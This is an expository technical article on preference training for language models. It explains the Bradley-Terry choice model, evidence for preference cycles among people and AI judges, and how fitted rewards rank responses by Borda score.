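# Alignment Objectives That Drop the Bradley-Terry Model of Human Choice

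## What does the Bradley-Terry model assume about human choice?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward answers that people prefer. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually also training on examples of good answers. In the common version, people compare answers, a statistical model turns their choices into a numerical score for every possible answer, and more training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The statistical model is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for experiments such as taste tests. It gives each option a single number and uses the gap between two options' numbers to compute the chance that one beats the other.

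Real preferences don't always fit this description. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Beginners and experts may want opposite things from an answer to the same question, and rewording the question may change one person's choice. Researchers have therefore designed training objectives that don't use the Bradley-Terry model, and a language model trained on one of these can behave quite differently. However, many of the objectives that train a model directly on preference pairs still use Bradley-Terry, according to *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026).

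### Prompts, pairs and labels

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, $y$, to a prompt, $x$, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This distribution is the model's policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the policy before preference training.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the reference policy produces two responses to each prompt and a human labeler marks the better one. For each judgment, the dataset stores the prompt, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$. Because reading a prompt takes effort, some teams ask labelers to judge more than two responses to each one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, labelers picked the best of four responses.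 For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine. Developers often split such rankings into pairs, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

Two research groups independently proposed learning from comparisons for reinforcement learning in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The method was later named "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, and used on chatbots. It was attractive because nobody had to write down a formula for good behaviour. People who can't specify what makes a summary good can still say which of two summaries is better.

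The quantity behind all these labels is the preference probability, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers one given response to another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats preference training as a kind of voting, write it as

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \Pr_{i}\,[\,\text{person } i \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } y'\,].$$

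A preference probability of 70% can mean that each person picks the first response seven times in ten, or that 70% of people always pick it and 30% never do. The stored triples do not identify who made each choice, so they cannot distinguish between these cases.

### The formula and where it came from

For two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model sets

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

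Machine-learning researchers call the score $r(x,y)$ the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

Several people arrived at this formula in different ways. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that each item, such as a specimen of handwriting, produces an impression on a mental scale that varies from one occasion to the next. A person comparing two specimens reports whichever made the stronger impression at that moment. Thurstone assumed that the impressions follow a normal distribution. If they instead follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve, also called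 the double exponential distribution), the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice, the two versions usually fit data about equally well.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 without knowing of Zermelo's work. According to *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982), Bradley was interested in tests of taste, smell and texture. No instrument measures how good a roast is, and tasters tire quickly, so it is easier to give them two samples at a time.

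In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from a rule about choice, with no mental scale at all. Luce's choice axiom covers sets of any size. Each option $i$ has a strength $w_i$, and the chance of picking it from a set $S$ is its share of the total:

$$P_S(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{k \in S} w_k}.$$

Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. For two options, the rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, with $w = e^{r}$. But choices that follow Bradley-Terry for pairs need not follow Luce's rule for larger sets. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that several kinds of Thurstone noise reproduce the Bradley-Terry formula exactly for pairs, while only the double exponential also reproduces Luce's rule for sets of three. Pairwise data can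 therefore fit Bradley-Terry perfectly without determining how the same people would choose among three options.

To estimate the scores, developers use maximum likelihood: they look for the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. Taking the negative logarithm of that probability and averaging over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ gives the logistic loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

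Suppose the data contained only one pair of responses, and 75% of people chose the same one. The loss would be lowest when $\sigma$ of the score gap equals 0.75, which means a gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.10. In a real system, a reward model produces the scores. It is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number. Once trained to lower the loss, it can score responses that no labeler saw.

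### From scores to a policy

A policy that did nothing except chase the highest score would drift toward odd text on which the reward model is unreliable, and would give the same response every time. Standard RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, which averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses and equals zero only when the two policies are identical. The objective is

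$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference policy and a small one lets it go further. (Some authors, Halpern and colleagues among them, use the same letter for the inverse.)

This problem has an exact solution:

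$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^{*}$ multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its scaled reward, $r/\beta$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $r = \beta\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ into the objective gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is optimal.

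Even when the reward model is correct, how often the trained policy produces each response depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to both responses in the earlier pair, which divides people 75 to 25 and has a reward gap of $\log 3$. At $\beta = 1$ the trained policy produces the two responses in the ratio 3 to 1, which matches people's preferences. At $\beta = 0.5$ the ratio is 9 to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is $3^{10}$ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, and the response that a quarter of people prefer almost never appears.

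Standard RLHF looks for $\pi^{*}$ by reinforcement learning: the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. That is expensive and often unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets there by running the closed form backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

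$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the remainder, written $s_\pi$ here, into the logistic loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\pi(y_w) - s_\pi(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\pi(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

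DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its target is the same $\pi^{*}$ as in RLHF, at least in the ideal case of plentiful data and a network flexible enough to represent it. The two methods can differ during training because the KL penalty in DPO holds only at the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute DPO's greater tendency to overfit to this difference. But DPO still assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so any flaw in that model as an account of human choice affects both methods.

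### Three assumptions

After decades of fitting the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices in food tests and consumer surveys, Bradley reported that it usually fits well, and that the failures tend to involve an item with some characteristic the others lack. He could check the fit because tasters compared the same few products dozens of times, which gave a direct estimate of each preference probability to compare with the model's prediction. Language data are much sparser, with a vast number of possible responses and few judgments on any one pair, so a bad fit can easily go unnoticed. Three of the model's assumptions are worth examining separately, although they overlap.

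One is that each response has one score. Numbers stand in a line, so if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then A has a higher score than B, B has a higher score than C, and most people must prefer A to C. This property is transitivity. The formula in fact requires something stricter, that odds multiply: if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by exactly 6 to 1. The gain is economy. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and the model describes all 45 preference probabilities with nine free numbers. It fails for a reader who wants accuracy but loses patience with length:

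Suppose a reader compares answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and each longer answer is more accurate. The reader prefers the 200-word answer to the 100-word one, and the 300-word answer to the 200-word one, but chooses the 100-word answer over the 300-word one because the difference in length seems too great.

No three scores can reproduce those choices. Raheja and Pochhi give the same general explanation for cycles, that different attributes dominate different comparisons.

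Another assumption is that one score serves everybody. Thurstone had already seen the danger in 1927. The theory began with a single observer judging the same items many times, and Thurstone thought it safe to extend it to a crowd only "if the group is not split in some curious way". Standard RLHF makes the extension regardless, treating labelers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. It fails for an audience with two kinds of reader:

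If half the people asking about a bug want only the corrected line of code and the other half want an explanation, the preference probability is 50%. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives both answers the same score, just as it would if nobody cared which one they received.

Pooling judgments can hide disagreement between judges, as in a small experiment in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, comparing each pair of diets five times, so each diet came up ten times per judge. The first judge chose diet 1 once and diets 2 and 3 seven times each. The second chose diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. A significance test on the combined totals of 8, 12 and 10 finds no sign that diet matters (the statistic is 1.07, and about 6 would be needed). A test for disagreement between the judges gives 8.50, and chance would produce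 a value at least that large less than 2% of the time. The sample is tiny, but Bradley already describes how to handle such disagreement by fitting separate scores to each group of judges and testing whether they differ. This requires a record of who made each judgment, which the usual dataset of triples leaves out.

Disagreement between people can also violate the Bradley-Terry formula without producing a cycle. If 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. These preferences are transitive. But scores that fit the first two pairs give each one odds of 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 2.25 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time instead of 60%.

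The remaining assumption is that a response's score does not depend on the other options or on how anyone puts the question. In Thurstone's simpler cases the same idea appears as the condition that the quality a judge sees in one specimen has no influence on the quality seen in the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, includes this among the model's standard limitations, along with its having no place for a tie. The wording of the question is enough to upset it:

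A labeler comparing two replies about a medicine picks the one that gives the dose when asked which is more helpful, but picks the one that says to call a pharmacist when asked which is safer.

A model trained on a dataset that mixes the two questions without recording which was which will fit one score to both. Luce's rule shows a different problem, which arises when options are added. Suppose someone picks a short answer half the time and a long one half the time, and then sees a second long answer almost identical to the first. The rule predicts that they will now pick the short answer a third of the time, but they will probably still pick it about half the time.

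### Three groups and three responses

One small population is enough to compare training objectives on equal terms. It has three groups, defined by how their members rank three responses, A, B and C, from best to worst. The first group, 40% of the population, ranks them A, B, C. The second, 35%, ranks them B, C, A, and the third, 25%, ranks them C, A, B. Each cell below gives the response that a group prefers in a comparison, and the last column adds up the shares.

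| Comparison | 40%: A, B, C | 35%: B, C, A | 25%: C, A, B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins 65 to 35 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B wins 75 to 25 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C wins 60 to 40 |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a loop called a Condorcet cycle. There is no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that a majority prefers to every other response, because each of the three loses one comparison. Yet each person has a consistent ranking and would give the same answers tomorrow, however the question is worded. The assumption that each response has one score for everybody is wrong here, and in the pooled data this looks like a failure of transitivity.

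No Bradley-Terry scores fit the table, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Odds of 65 to 35 times odds of 75 to 25 come to about 5.6 to 1, so scores that matched the top two rows would predict that 85% of people prefer A to C, but only 40% do. Hamilton and colleagues give another form of the same test, the product rule, under which a cycle must be as likely as its reverse. If three people drawn at random each judge one of the pairs, the chance that their answers form the cycle in the table is 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.60, or about 29%. The chance that they form the reverse cycle is 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 3.5%.

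The logistic loss still has a minimum on such data, and training will find scores near it. If developers sample all pairs equally often, those scores rank responses by their average preference probability, known as the Borda score. Other objectives produce different policies from the same three percentages. Some use only the percentages, so they give the same result whether the data come from three groups or from identical people who each waver between responses at these odds. Others are designed to recover the groups, which requires information that the table doesn't contain. Later sections compute the result of each objective on this example.

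## How often do human preferences run in cycles?

The three-group example was designed to contain a cycle. Outside such examples, cycles can appear in one person's choices, or only when many people's choices are combined. Psychologists have looked for cycles in individuals since the 1960s, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles. There is less evidence about majority preferences between chatbot answers, and most of it consists of theorems and tests on AI judges.

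### Cycles in one person's choices

The best-known experiment comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), by the psychologist Amos Tversky. It used five gambles in which a better chance of winning always came with a smaller prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
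| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a disc, with no number, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to overlook the small difference between neighbours and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. He expected them to choose e over a, because the difference in chances between those two is easy to see. Tversky tested 18 students in a first session, kept the eight whose choices leaned towards this pattern, and had each of them choose between all ten pairs 20 times. Most of the eight followed the predicted pattern. This suggests that some people choose in cycles, but we can't estimate how many from a hand-picked sample.

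People don't always repeat their choices, so the test had to use frequencies. Tversky's condition, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if a person picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, they also pick x over z at least half the time.

Critics replied that noise could account for the violations. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, describe a dispute that has gone back and forth ever since. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and argued that transitive preferences plus noise could have produced them. In 2010 and 2011 Regenwetter and colleagues raised a different objection: a person may have a consistent ranking at every moment, but not the same ranking every time. They proposed testing a different condition, the triangle inequality:

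$$P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - P(x \succ z) \le 1.$$

Any single ranking satisfies this inequality, because ranking x above y and y above z means ranking x above z. Any mixture of rankings therefore satisfies it too. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* explains that the converse also holds for up to five options. If the choice frequencies satisfy every such inequality, some mixture of rankings can produce them. In that study, people with damage to the front of the brain saw items in sets of five and chose 15 times between each pair. Their preferences were unstable but still transitive in this sense.

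Choices can violate weak stochastic transitivity and still satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose one person produced the percentages from the three-group example, picking A over B 65% of the time, B over C 75% of the time and A over C only 40% of the time. That violates weak stochastic transitivity, but 0.65 + 0.75 − 0.40 is exactly 1, the most the triangle inequality allows. The person could be switching between the three groups' rankings, holding them 40%, 35% and 25% of the time, without ever having a cyclic preference. Conversely, frequencies of 90%, 90% and 50% for the same three pairs satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 is 1.3, so no mixture of rankings could produce them.

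The choice of test therefore matters a lot. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that Kalenscher and colleagues had used a numerical index that no model of choice supports to identify intransitive people. Brown and colleagues reclassified the participants using the two conditions above. Stricter testing hasn't ended the argument, however. Butler and Pogrebna reported in 2018 that some choices fail both conditions, and Birnbaum answered that shifting rankings and occasional mistakes together could also explain those choices.

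Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to settle the question with response times. They rely on the long-established findings that people make easy choices faster than hard ones and with fewer errors. Noise is most likely to flip a choice when someone likes both options about equally, and such choices tend to be slow. So if noise caused a cycle, at least one choice in it should be slow.

They first tested this idea on data from two existing gamble experiments, counting a choice as fast if a participant's average time for that pair was below their own median time. In data from Davis-Stober and colleagues, the average participant violated weak stochastic transitivity on about 20 of 95 possible cycles, and every choice was fast in 54% of those violations. In data from Kalenscher and colleagues, which Brown and colleagues had also reanalysed, the average participant violated it on about 47 of 306, and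 every choice was fast in 90% of those violations. If speed were unrelated to cycles, only about one in eight three-way cycles would contain only fast choices.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' full method is more demanding. In an ordinary noisy-choice model, a person picks x over y when $u(x) - u(y) + \varepsilon > 0$, where $u$ is the value of an option and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They replace the difference in values with a strength of preference, $v(x,y)$, which only has to change sign when the options swap places, so preferences can form cycles. They then work out the conditions under which choice frequencies and response times together determine the sign of $v$, whatever form the noise takes. A substantial share of the violations of transitivity meet these conditions, and they conclude that no model built on transitive preferences can explain those violations, even if the preferences shift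 over time.

The most common cycles in these data run in the opposite direction to Tversky's. People repeatedly give up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accept a much worse chance for a much larger prize and end up where they started. The reader in the earlier example, who accepts each small increase in length but rejects the total, behaves in a similar way. But both experiments used gambles, which differ in only a couple of numbers, and both asked the same question many times. A typical preference dataset records neither repeated choices by one person nor how long each took, so nobody can apply this method to it. (Changes in one person's answer when the wording changes are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

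### Cycles in a majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study how often to expect cycles in majority preferences when each person's ranking is consistent. They require only that a reward model give one response a higher score than another whenever more than half of people prefer it. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, so a population's preferences can meet this requirement and still violate the Bradley-Terry formula.

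Leaving ties aside, they prove that suitable scores exist exactly when the majority's preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. Scores can't reproduce a cycle, as the three-group example showed. If there is no cycle, some response beats all the others and can have the top score. The response that beats all the remaining ones can have the second-highest score, and so on.

Liu and colleagues also show that checking for cycles of three is enough to tell whether any cycle exists. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If a majority also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If a majority prefers A to C instead, then A, C and D form a cycle. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

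Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and a population can be described by the share of people who hold each ranking. In a simulation that sampled sets of these shares, about 6% produced a cycle. That is a proportion of all conceivable populations, and it doesn't show which of them exist. A cycle also requires the groups to be fairly similar in size. In the three-group example, the cycle ends if enough newcomers join who all rank A first, B second and C third. Once they make up more than a sixth of the enlarged population, most people prefer A to C, and A beats both rivals.

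Cycles become much more likely as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues first assume that each labeler picks a ranking completely at random, with all rankings equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture. With at least three labelers and $n$ responses, they prove that

$$\Pr(\text{at least one Condorcet cycle}) \;\ge\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Counting trios of responses shows why. Three people can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these give a cycle, or 1 in 18. Among 300 responses there are 100 trios that don't overlap, and under random ranking each is a separate chance for a cycle. The chance that none of the 100 has one is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%.

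A second theorem does not require all rankings to be equally likely. Each response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A labeler picks a favourite by Luce's choice rule, sets it aside, and applies the rule again to the rest until the ranking is complete. If every weight lies between two fixed positive limits, the same kind of bound holds, but its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

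Condorcet winners become rare under the same assumptions, but more slowly. With $m$ labelers, where $m$ is at least three and stays fixed, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly as

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2\rceil},$$

where $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is half of $m$, rounded up. For three labelers this is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the chance. For any even number of labelers it is $1/n$. If there is no winner, there must be a cycle. But a cycle doesn't rule out a winner: Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth narrowly beats all of them. The distinction matters for Nash learning, which mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner.

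### What random rankings assume

Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, a reward model can't accurately capture human preferences, but their theorems support a narrower claim. Under the Luce ranking model, preference probabilities in the whole population follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Unless some weights are equal, a majority always prefers the response with the greater weight, so cycles appear only when a small number of labelers represents the population.

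Suppose two-thirds of a population prefer one response to another. In a random group of three, the majority prefers the wrong one 26% of the time. In a group of 101, this happens less than once in a thousand. Given enough responses and only a few labelers, some of these sampling errors will almost certainly line up in a cycle. Preference datasets do have few judgments per pair, so the theorems may describe the raw data quite well. But smoothing out this sort of error is exactly what fitting a Bradley-Terry model is good for. (Impartial culture is a special case. The population is tied on every pair, so even a large sample splits one way or the other by accident.)

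Fixed limits on the weights also mean that no response can be overwhelmingly better than the rest, so each response has more serious competitors as more responses are added. Real responses to a prompt may include wrong answers that almost everybody rejects and near-copies that almost nobody can tell apart.

The labelers' rankings are also independent of one another, whereas real opinions tend to have some structure. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, review conditions that rule out majority cycles. The easiest to picture is single-peakedness, where the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less as they get farther from the voter's favourite point in either direction. If people disagreed only about how long an answer should be, their preferences could easily look like this, and the majority would have a consistent ranking. The three-group example can't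 fit this pattern because each response is somebody's last choice, and with three options on a line, the middle one is never last.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles and single-peaked rankings in a benchmark where the "voters" are measures such as accuracy and speed and the options are language models. They searched sets of three measures and found cycles in 51 of 57 exam subjects. Yet rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked. These figures don't directly measure human preferences, but they show that the frequency of cycles depends strongly on which voters and options are involved.

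### Rates measured on language-model responses

Ordinary preference data are poorly suited to detecting cycles. A dataset with only two responses for each prompt can't contain a cycle. If labelers rank several responses, as they did for InstructGPT, each labeler's pairs are transitive by construction, so a cycle could appear only when labelers disagree with each other.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports cycles in preference data but does not say how common they are. The team assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million for training. They describe cycles as clusters of inconsistent labels over similar prompts and responses. Typical causes are near-ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and groups of annotators who want different things. They place most cycles in the roughly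 one quarter of the data that is subjective or contentious. Their pipeline removes or flips many labels that conflict with a reward model trained on human-verified choices, so the finished dataset would understate the number of cycles. The models trained on it use Bradley-Terry and performed better than earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks, which suggests that cycles do not greatly hinder performance on such tests.

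*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) drew sets of 64 responses to a prompt and compared every pair. In 73.8% of the sets, the response with the highest Borda score was also a Condorcet winner. Three people ranking 64 responses at random would produce a Condorcet winner only about 30% of the time. All the comparisons were made by LLaMA3-PM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict preferences, rather than by people. The responses came from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model of the same size. The paper used three datasets, covering summaries, general helpfulness and instruction following, and doesn't specify which one the 73.8% figure describes.

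Some of the other 26.2% of response sets may also have a Condorcet winner, just not the response with the highest Borda score, so the share of prompts with no winner may be lower than 26.2%. Sets with a winner may still contain cycles among the lower-ranked responses. In practice, picking by Borda score did only slightly worse than solving for the Nash equilibrium, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points when another AI judge compared the chosen responses with reference answers.

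Other researchers have counted cycles in AI judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected three language models' answers to each instruction in the AlpacaEval benchmark and had a judge compare every pair of answers in both orders. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used Llama 3 judges on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and also varied the order of the answers. The table shows their results alongside those from the gamble experiments.

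| Source | Who chose | Between what | Rate of cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | People, with repeated choices | Gambles | 15% and 21% of possible cycles, in two experiments |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Answers from three models | 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers from three models | 20.9% to 22.9% of instructions |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3 8B | Responses in two preference datasets | 10.8% overall |

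The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the experiments counted different things. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed the most cycles when the three models being compared were similar in quality, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's formed many in every case. The cycles were partly caused by position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they ranked with GPT-4-Turbo, because the occasional cycles on single prompts cancelled out.

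These judges are now several generations old, and stronger models seem to be more consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the choices of 20 models on material from the question-and-answer site Quora and found fewer cycles in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). Position bias may explain some of this, because the correlation weakened to −0.60 without the six most biased models, and a rank-based correlation was no longer statistically significant.

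The old debate about people's preferences now extends to language models. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested Llama models against both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, and found more violations of the mixture model. Only Llama 3 8B Instruct violated both. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Even with the wording and order held fixed, noise around one ranking couldn't explain the models' inconsistent choices. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better.

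Cities have a correct order by population, so when a model compares their populations inconsistently, the inconsistency comes from the model. Similarly, when an AI judge supplies the labels for preference training, some of its cycles may not exist in human preferences. A learned judge can also fail to reproduce cycles that people do have, and a Bradley-Terry reward model cannot represent cycles at all.

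The most important rate for choosing a training objective is how often majority preferences among a model's responses to the same prompt form a cycle, and none of the rates above measures this. To measure it, researchers would need at least three responses per prompt and separate judgments of every pair from a large sample of people. With only a few judges per pair, they would find many of the accidental cycles that Liu, Long and colleagues' theorems predict, even if the whole population's majority preferences had none.

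## What does a model converge to when Bradley-Terry is fitted anyway?

When preferences form a cycle, fitted Bradley-Terry scores can't predict every pair correctly, but they still rank responses exactly by Borda score, a measure that comes from a voting rule.

### The Borda theorem

Fix a prompt, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which developers draw the two responses in each comparison. In symbols, the Borda score of a response is

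$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

A response compared with itself counts as a tie, or ½. The theorem assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted reward, meaning that each response can take any score regardless of the others' scores. Then one response gets a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the logistic loss, its derivative with respect to each score $r(y)$ is zero. That gives

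$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for $y$. It equals $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$. The function $f$ is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, so a higher Borda score requires a higher $r(y)$.

For some data, no finite scores minimize the loss. If one response wins every comparison, for instance, the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises. A small penalty on the squared scores solves this. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that when all pairs are equally common, the penalty only adds a term $\lambda r(y)$ to the left side of the equation. Like the rest of that side, the term increases with $r(y)$, so the ranking stays the same.

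Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo, who assumed, as several later authors did, that the Bradley-Terry model was true. They credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with a version close to the one above. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the result to RLHF and used it to study hidden context, which is anything, such as the labeler's identity or the criterion they applied, that affects a person's choice but is missing from the data. Since the fit uses only the pooled preference probabilities, it implicitly averages over hidden context by Borda's rule.

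Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. With only two kinds of answer, Borda's rule is the same as a majority vote, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts the minority who need the money.

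### Which response wins in the three-group example?

In the three-group example, suppose developers draw all pairs equally often. The fitted rewards are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. The theorem guarantees that these scores reproduce each response's average win rate, but they get every single pair wrong:

| Comparison | Share of people | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
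| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

Each prediction is 17 percentage points too low. The errors run in the same direction around the cycle, so they cancel in every response's average. The fit reverses two of the three majorities. It achieves only about 12% of the reduction in logistic loss that would come from predicting the true percentages instead of 50% for every pair.

These small differences in reward can still have a large effect on the policy. If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability, the trained policy is as follows:

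| KL penalty, $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |

So without a KL penalty the model always answers B, although 65% of people prefer A to B.

B's win also depends on how often each response appears in the comparison data. The next table changes only those frequencies and keeps the population fixed.

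| Share of A, B and C in the data | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 51.7% | 53.3% | 45.0% | B |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 55.0% | 52.5% | 40.0% | A |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 55.5% | C |

Any of the three responses can rank first, depending on how common each is in the data. Adding more of one response helps whichever response beats it, because that response then wins a larger share of its comparisons. When A and C are equally common, A overtakes B once B makes up more than 40% of the data. In practice, the compared responses often come from the reference policy, so the model's existing tendencies affect which response people appear to prefer.

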